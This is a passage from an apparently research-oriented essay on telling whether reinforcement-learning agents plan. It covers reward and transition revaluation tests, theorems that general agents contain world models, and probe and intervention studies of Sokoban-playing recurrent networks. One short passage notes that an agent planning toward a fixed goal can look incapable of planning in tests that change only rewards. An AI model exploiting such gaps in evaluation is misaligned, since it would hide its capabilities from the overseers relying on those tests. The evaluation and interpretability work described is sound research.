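Suppose T1 gives 4 units of food and T2 gives 2 units of water, and a learner of this kind has trained both sets of action values while moving at random. If it needs food and water equally, it values left at 3.60 and right at 2.04 at x, and left at 2.54 and right at 2.00 at y, so it goes left at both. If it then becomes full enough that food counts for a quarter as much, left falls to 0.90 and right to 1.36 at x, while at y left falls to 1.02 and right stays at 2.00. It now goes right at both, although it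 has no transition model.

The method fails if T1 starts to provide less food, because the food values themselves are then out of date. The standard LoCA setup changes the amount of reward and gives the same kind of reward at both goals, so this learner would fail it. A test that feeds an agent until it is full, or tells it that one kind of point has lost its value, does not rule out this learner.

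An agent could store two complete policies, "go left" and "go right", and choose between them according to the last reward it received at T1. Like the latent-state learner in the two-step task, it would have had to learn this rule from earlier changes. A frozen network trained on thousands of varied episodes could have learned it, but an agent that has only ever received a reward of 4 at T1 could not.

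Adding more goals and reward values does not help much in telling planning apart from stored routes. With ten goals, the agent needs only ten stored routes from each place and a rule for picking the best goal. The experimenter also has to change the connections between places so that the stored routes no longer work.

The same NeurIPS reviewer suggested that a model-free agent called The Brute, which memorizes action sequences and their returns, might adapt very quickly. In the five-place line, it would store a return of 3.6 for "left, left" from x and 1.8 for "right, right". One trip to T1 after the change would lower the return for "left, left" to 0.9, and the agent would choose "right, right" next time.

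This agent would have a low LoCA regret, since it relearns quickly in phase 3. But it would fail a strict test of its first choice, because visits that start at z do not change the return it has stored for a sequence that starts at x. It could pass if it stored where each sequence ends and looked up the current reward there. That would already be a crude form of planning, in which the agent predicts only where whole routes end. Blocking the way between y and T2, and letting the agent discover the block from y, would show whether it can do more.

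### Planning and still failing

A planner can fail because its model is wrong or because it relies on outdated values, as MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 may have done. It can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to how well it plans.

It may update its model slowly. The NeurIPS reviewer's example was an agent that learns in small steps because its environment is highly random. Suppose a full planner in the five-place line moves its estimate of T1's reward only 1% of the way toward what it observes on each visit. After k visits, the estimate is

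1 + 3 × 0.99ᵏ

The planner turns right at y once the estimate falls below 2.47, which takes 72 visits, and at x once the estimate falls below 2, which takes 110. From the 72nd visit to the 109th, it goes right at y and left at x, as the SR learner does. The experimenter can tell the two apart by adding more visits to T1, because the planner will eventually turn right at x too, while the SR learner will keep going left at x however often it visits T1.

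Another planner may have its goal fixed in its weights. If T1 always gave the most reward during training, the network can learn to plan routes to T1 regardless of its current reward. When that reward drops, the network keeps going to T1 and appears to act out of habit. An experimenter could detect its planning by keeping the rewards the same and changing the routes, for example by making the door at the right end lead to T1 and the door at the left end to T2. A network with fixed action values would go left, while a planner that had learned about the new doors would go right.

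This kind of failure is particularly important for safety. A system that plans toward a fixed goal can find new ways to reach it, but would look incapable of planning in a test that changes only rewards.

Finally, the agent may have no way to learn about the change, as when it is a frozen network without memory. Even a perfect planner would fail in that case.

A small calculation shows how much these alternatives matter. Suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent plans, that a planner would pass 90% of the time and that other agents would pass 30% of the time, mostly through replay. A pass raises the probability of planning to

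0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

If a better design cuts the other agents' pass rate to 5%, a pass raises the probability to 82% and a failure lowers it to about 3%. But if half of all planners would fail because they were slow to learn, had a fixed goal or never received the information, a failure lowers it only to 12%. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate that either result is more informative when the test rules out other explanations for it.

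### What broadly successful agents must have learned

A revaluation test measures how an agent responds to one or a few changes. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind concern agents that do well across many changes or goals.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes near-optimal decisions after each of a large set of changes. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how.

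The proof recovers this model by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a hidden switch is on with an unknown probability p, and an agent earns 1 for guessing correctly whether it is on. The experimenter announces that they will force the switch off with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The switch is then on with probability (1 − q)p, and a perfect agent changes its guess from "on" to "off" when this equals 0.5. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.375, p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with many changes to many variables recovers all the causes that affect the agent's payoff, except in rare, finely tuned cases. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the possible error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall.

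The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- It copes with changes to every variable in the environment, and with random mixtures of such changes.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff.

The last assumption excludes mazes, because each step affects where the agent is. Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended to such tasks. They also don't consider changes to the payoff itself, the kind of change the standard LoCA setup makes.

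Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover tasks with many steps. They consider new goals in an unchanging environment. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach x, then step left, then reach T2", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The theorem applies to an agent that achieves every goal up to depth n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe its choices for different goals can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

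√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. Even with δ = 0.9, it is at most 0.18. If an action always leads to the same state, P is 0 or 1 and the error is 0.

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a certain step succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent will try it 100 times. The agent can aim for at most r successes or for more than r, and its first action must show which it chose. A perfect agent aims for more than r when r is small and switches when r reaches about 80. The switching point reveals the success rate without anyone having to look inside the agent.

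In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered an accurate model on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the result does not hold for agents that only pursue goals they can reach with their next action. Such an agent can perform its task perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

The proof assumes a finite, fully observable environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The T1-zone meets this last condition only if the restart after each episode counts as part of the environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that do, provided δ is below 0.5, and to partially observable environments.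 It also shows that the agent need only succeed at a much smaller set of goals.

None of these theorems shows that an agent searches. Suppose a printed table lists the best next step from every place to every destination. A reader could reconstruct much of the map from this table, but a traveler who looks up one step at a time does not plan a route. Richens and colleagues likewise write that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

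The best argument for inferring planning is that no network could store a separate answer for every goal. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. An agent that handles them all therefore has to compute its answers from something more compact. This makes planning more plausible, but the network might use rules of thumb without ever evaluating a predicted outcome.

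Changing a connection helps distinguish the printed table from the map. The table becomes wrong as soon as a road closes, while a traveler with a map can cross out the road and find another way. Good performance on many goals shows what information an agent has, and transition revaluation shows whether it can update that information in one place and use it in another. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment, which is another reason not to rely on reward changes alone.

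### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the cheese were usually on the left, a mouse that knew this would go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

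This resembles a revaluation test, but it does not restrict how the system learns about the change. The mouse may learn from repeated trials, including trials in which it makes the choice being tested. Plain Q-learning would adapt under these conditions, so the learner and its training process together count as an agent, although the same learner fails every revaluation test. Passing a revaluation test requires more than agency in this sense, because the learner must adapt its choice without practicing it again.

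Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy from changes made afterward. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. On this view, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat and its design process together are. Likewise, a reinforcement learning process is an agent, while the frozen policy it produces generally is not. Recurrent networks that adapt through memory are an exception, since their choices can still change after training.

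A frozen network that fails a revaluation test may still behave in a goal-directed way, because training selected that behavior for its consequences. But if the network could have learned about the change, the failure does suggest that it will not adjust its behavior when those consequences change.

Their method also offers a useful control. To test whether a system responds to a change because of what its own action leads to, they cut the link between the action and its effects, and make sure the system can learn that the link is gone. In the five-place line, the experimenter could make every first step lead to a random goal. A planner that has learned this would gain nothing by changing direction when T1's reward drops. If an agent still switches, something other than the expected results of its choice must be causing the switch.

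### What each result supports

The table assumes that the agent mastered the original task and that the experimenter recorded its first choices after the change.

| Result | Conclusion it supports | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Passes reward revaluation while training continues | New information reached places the agent had not revisited | Planning, replay, an SR, separate values for reward types, generalization between places |
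| Passes the standard LoCA test from all starting positions | The agent did more than plain Q-learning or an SR under the old policy | Planning, replay, generalization between places |
| Passes reward revaluation with frozen weights | The agent used its memory or prompt to change its choice | Planning, stored policies, an SR, separate values for reward types |
| Passes with frozen weights and new combinations of routes and rewards | The agent combined facts that it had not seen together | Planning, or another learned way of combining them |
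| Does well on many goals of great depth | An observer can recover a world model from its choices | Planning, or rules that encode the same information |
| Switches only near T2 | It has taken in at least part of the change | An SR under the old policy, or a planner that has not fully updated its model |
| Fails when rewards change but passes when routes change | It can find new routes to its old goal | Planning toward a fixed goal, or a failure to register the new reward |
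| Fails although it can report the change | It did not use the new information in its choice | Outdated values, a poor planner, a fixed goal, or no planning |
| Fails without any way to learn about the change | None about planning | All of them |

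## Checking the verdict against the network's internals

An agent may pass a strict revaluation test by looking up a stored route, or fail one because it plans toward a fixed goal. Its activations can help show whether it planned. A planner has to predict something about the future before it acts, so an experimenter can look for that prediction, change it and see whether the agent acts differently. Researchers have done this in unusual detail with small networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

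### Planning judged by behavior

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on levels with four boxes. They used a model-free training method and built in no world model. The network keeps activations for each square of the board. In each layer, small filters update a square's activations from those of the squares around it, and the results carry over to the next move as memory. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*.

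Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects, because a network might learn to imitate a planner almost perfectly without containing a recognizable search. They expected a planner to handle new situations. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of levels it had never seen, while I2A, an agent with a built-in component for simulating future steps, solved 84%. When the team raised the number of boxes from four to seven, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by only 3.5%.

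They also expected a planner to need less data. When they trained DRC(3,3) on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels. For a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5%.

Finally, a planner should perform better when given more computation. In a *thinking-time test*, the experimenter holds the agent still at the start of a level so that the network runs extra ticks on the same picture. Up to 10 extra steps improved DRC's results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A recurrent network without the grid of activations did not improve.

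These are not revaluation tests, because the rules and rewards stay the same across levels and the agent never has to revise something it learned earlier. It can see the whole board at every step, so it doesn't have to remember a change in one place when it chooses in another. Rules of thumb could also explain some of the results. For example, extra ticks might help simply because information needs time to travel from square to square.

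An agent can also do well on all three measures and still fail a reward revaluation. In training, every box on a target earned the same reward, and the network's only input was the board. If an experimenter froze the weights and then doubled the value of one target, the agent could plan every push and still ignore the change, because its input would not include the new value.

### Reading the plan

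Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and they defined two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never". If the agent is going to push a box two squares right and then two squares down, the second concept has the values right, right, down and down for the four squares the box leaves.

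To find out whether the network represents these concepts, the team trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a given piece of information from a network's activations. The simplest probes each took as input only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. Each had 160 adjustable weights, too few to compute a plan by itself. The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

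Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would usually be right. The team therefore scored the probes by *macro F1*. For each value, F1 combines the share of the probe's answers that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five values, so always answering "never" scores at most 0.2. Averaging the F1 scores that the team reports for each value gives the following results:

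| What the probe sees | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One square, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 3-by-3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3-by-3 patch, layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A square's activations therefore contain far more information about its future than the board shows at that square. A larger input patch improved the board probes much more than the network probes, which suggests the network stores most of this information at the square itself.

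### How the plan forms

The team then applied the probes after every tick and drew the results as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once, until the pieces met, a pattern known as *bidirectional search*.

Some routes changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the probe's arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, they led the box along a longer route that kept the level solvable. In other levels, two routes led to the same target until one switched to a free target. Bush and colleagues take these corrections as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. These are selected examples, though, and the arrows don't show what caused the corrections.

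A more specific thinking-time test gives better evidence. The team built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target at the entrance with a box next to it. Pushing the nearer box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. If the network has to work backward from the far end, longer corridors should require more thinking time. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed 0 extra steps for corridors of length 2, 1 for length 6, 2 for length 10 and 3 for length 14. The general benefits of extra time at the start, such as a more settled memory, would not obviously produce this pattern.

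The team also added or removed walls in the middle of an episode, which comes close to transition revaluation with frozen weights. In all five published examples with a new wall, the arrows moved to another route. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the arrows changed in three examples and stayed the same in two. Unlike the agent in Sutton's shortcut maze, this one had the opening in full view, so a lack of exploration can't explain the two failures. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching. Because the agent could see the changes from where it had to choose, these examples don't test whether it can remember a change it saw elsewhere.

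### Changing the plan

If the network uses these arrows to choose its actions, changing them should change what it does. A probe has a list of weights wₖ for each value k, and adding this list to a square's activations g makes the network represent that value more strongly:

g′ = g + wₖ

The team built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long path, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the shorter option. The team then added "never" to the squares of the shorter option and a direction to the first square of the longer one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level using the longer option. As a control, the team added random lists of numbers of similar size.

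| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls are important because each level has only two routes, so anything that disrupts the shorter one may send the agent along the other. Some random controls did this far more often than others, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The trained probes did better than the random controls in every layer, but the evidence for boxes is much stronger in layer 3 than in layer 1. Leaving out the "never" part lowered success rates, more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

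Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption. In 200 levels with a corridor like the one above, the agent always blocked the entrance and failed unless it had extra time to think. The team changed layer 2 to mark the entrance as a square that the agent would later step onto. The agent then often pushed the nearby box out of the way and solved the level. The intervention concerned a later step but changed the agent's first push, as one would expect if the network checks its present action against its plan.

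Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million training steps and found that those with more readable plans gained more from extra thinking. This is weaker evidence than the interventions provide, because many abilities improve together during training.

### From a readable plan to a mechanism

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a similar DRC(3,3) network with 1.29 million weights. On hard levels, their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

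The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, its plan was less accurate than at the same point in other episodes (an F1 of 51% compared with 68%). The plan then improved about 60% faster per step than it did outside circles. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start of an episode eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to take extra thinking time. An agent that already does this will gain less from a thinking-time test, so the experimenter should also count the agent's own pauses and detours as thinking time.

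The team distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the plan with the highest value. They could not find a representation of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) traced much of the procedure in the network's weights. Each layer of the network has 32 *channels*, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board. Many channels stand for a direction. If a "right" channel is active at a square, the network plans to move a box or the agent right from there.

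The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The network activates the direction channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Filters copy this activity to the next square in the same direction, forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker filters add turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a route and erases it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

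The filters in step 2 contain part of a world model, because they represent where a move leads. When the team cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. This shows that the network can represent competing plans and select between them, which the 2024 work had not found.

The network chooses whichever route connects to a target first, rather than comparing expected rewards. Suppose a box can reach one target in four pushes and another in eight, and each tick extends a route by one square from both ends. Both routes start with their first and last pushes in place, so the shorter one connects after one tick and the longer one after three. The shorter route then suppresses the other. The real network can extend a route by several squares per tick, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that it follows the same principle,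 and they used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

The amount of reward at each target does not affect this race. If the farther target became ten times as valuable, the network would still favor the nearer one with the same weights. It would therefore fail a reward revaluation test even though it can plan around a new wall.

To check that these channels matter, the team erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The team found similar channels and filters in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

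### A foraging agent

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied an agent's behavior together with its activations in a less orderly environment. The agent, a recurrent network trained with the model-free method PPO, must find food and water and avoid predators in a 96-by-96-square arena. It sees only 9 by 11 squares at a time. In a new arena, it first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where it had found food.

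The team modeled which food patch the agent returned to. The agent preferred patches where it had eaten less, met fewer predators and seen more cows, its source of food. Patches run out as the agent eats, so this preference may reflect a response to changed rewards, but a rule such as "avoid patches where you have eaten a lot" could produce the same choices. The agent was present when patches ran out, and this happened throughout training, so it could have learned such a rule.

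The team could also read the agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past and future from the network's activations, with better than chance accuracy. They could no longer do this when they removed an extra training task that required the network to output the agent's current position, so training for reward alone had not been enough to produce a readable map. Without the extra task, the agent also did worse in large arenas, which suggests that position information is useful to it.

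A decoder can predict an agent's future position from its activations even if the agent hasn't planned to go there. These agents often return to their starting point, so their current position may already reveal which way they will tend to move. An experimenter could check this by training a second decoder on the current position alone and measuring how much accuracy the other activations add. To show that the agent uses the prediction, the experimenter would also have to change it and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

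### When probes and interventions mislead

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. In their 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how often changing what a probe reads changed the agent's next action in the intended way:

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% |
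| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The probe for the agent's steps was fairly accurate, but intervening with it had little effect on what the agent did. The probe may have found the wrong activations, so the network could still be using its planned steps. When the experimenters could try all three alternative directions, interventions with this probe succeeded 20.7% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) changed the agent-movement channels directly and succeeded in 53.2% of cases. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

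A high success rate for an intervention can also be misleading. The most effective intervention, at 99.7%, changed channels that hold only the next action, which any network that acts must represent somewhere, whether or not it plans. To get evidence of planning, researchers have to change the network's prediction about a later step or its outcome and check whether an earlier choice changes.

Interventions can also push activations outside their normal range. Bush and colleagues varied the strength of their interventions and found that weak ones had too little effect, while very strong ones no longer steered the agent reliably. Changing more squares helped at low strength but hurt at high strength. An experimenter should therefore use the weakest intervention that works, compare it with random changes of the same size, and check that the agent can still do the rest of its task.

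Sokoban also makes planning unusually easy to find. The whole board is visible, moves have predictable effects, and the network has a set of activations for each square. Boxes and targets are obvious starting points for a search from both ends. Bush and colleagues report evidence from another type of network and preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A language model has no grid of activations that matches the places in a story, so an experimenter might not know where to look. If a probe finds no plan, the model may still represent one in another form.

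### A combined procedure

The tests are more informative together because they have different weaknesses. The corridor with six doors and six rooms, proposed earlier for frozen agents, can serve as an example. The experimenter first checks that the agent can find the best room, then goes through five steps:

1. **Run the revaluation test.** As before, the agent discovers extra food in a poor room and then chooses a door. A pass shows that it combined the new amount with what it had learned about the doors. After a failure, repeat the test with changed connections instead of changed food, to check for planning toward a fixed goal.

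2. **Vary the thinking time.** Place empty rooms between the doors and the food, so that some routes are longer. Hold the agent still in the corridor for different numbers of steps before it chooses. If longer routes require more time, the agent probably works through the route before acting. If extra time makes no difference, it may use a stored answer, or it may have finished planning earlier. The agent needs to have practiced standing still during training, or the pause itself could confuse it.

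3. **Probe for the predicted future.** Before the agent moves, try to read which room it will reach. Compare the probe with one that sees only the door the agent is about to choose. The connections change between episodes, so the door alone doesn't identify the room. A probe that does better shows that the network has information about where its choice leads. After the food changes, the predicted room should switch before the agent takes its first step.

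4. **Change the prediction.** In an episode without a change in food, make the network represent room E as its destination. If room E is behind door 2 in one episode and door 5 in another, the same intervention should lead the agent to door 2 and then to door 5. This would show that the predicted destination affects the choice. If the agent always goes to door 2, the intervention has probably changed a stored action.

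5. **Repeat the revaluation test under intervention.** This step is a proposal. Bush and colleagues changed walls and plans in separate experiments, and this would combine the two. Let the agent discover the extra food, but keep its predicted destination at the old room while it chooses. If it goes back to its old door, while random changes of the same size have no such effect, its pass depended on that prediction. If it still chooses the new door, it may have passed by another mechanism, or the network may hold a second copy of the plan. Bush and colleagues could read a plan in all three layers, so the experimenter should also try changing several layers at once.

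The last step can also help explain a failure. If the agent stuck to its old door in step 1, the experimenter can find the activations that represent the amount of food in the poor room and edit them to represent more. If the agent then chooses the correct door, it can use the information, and the problem was in how it learned or remembered the change.
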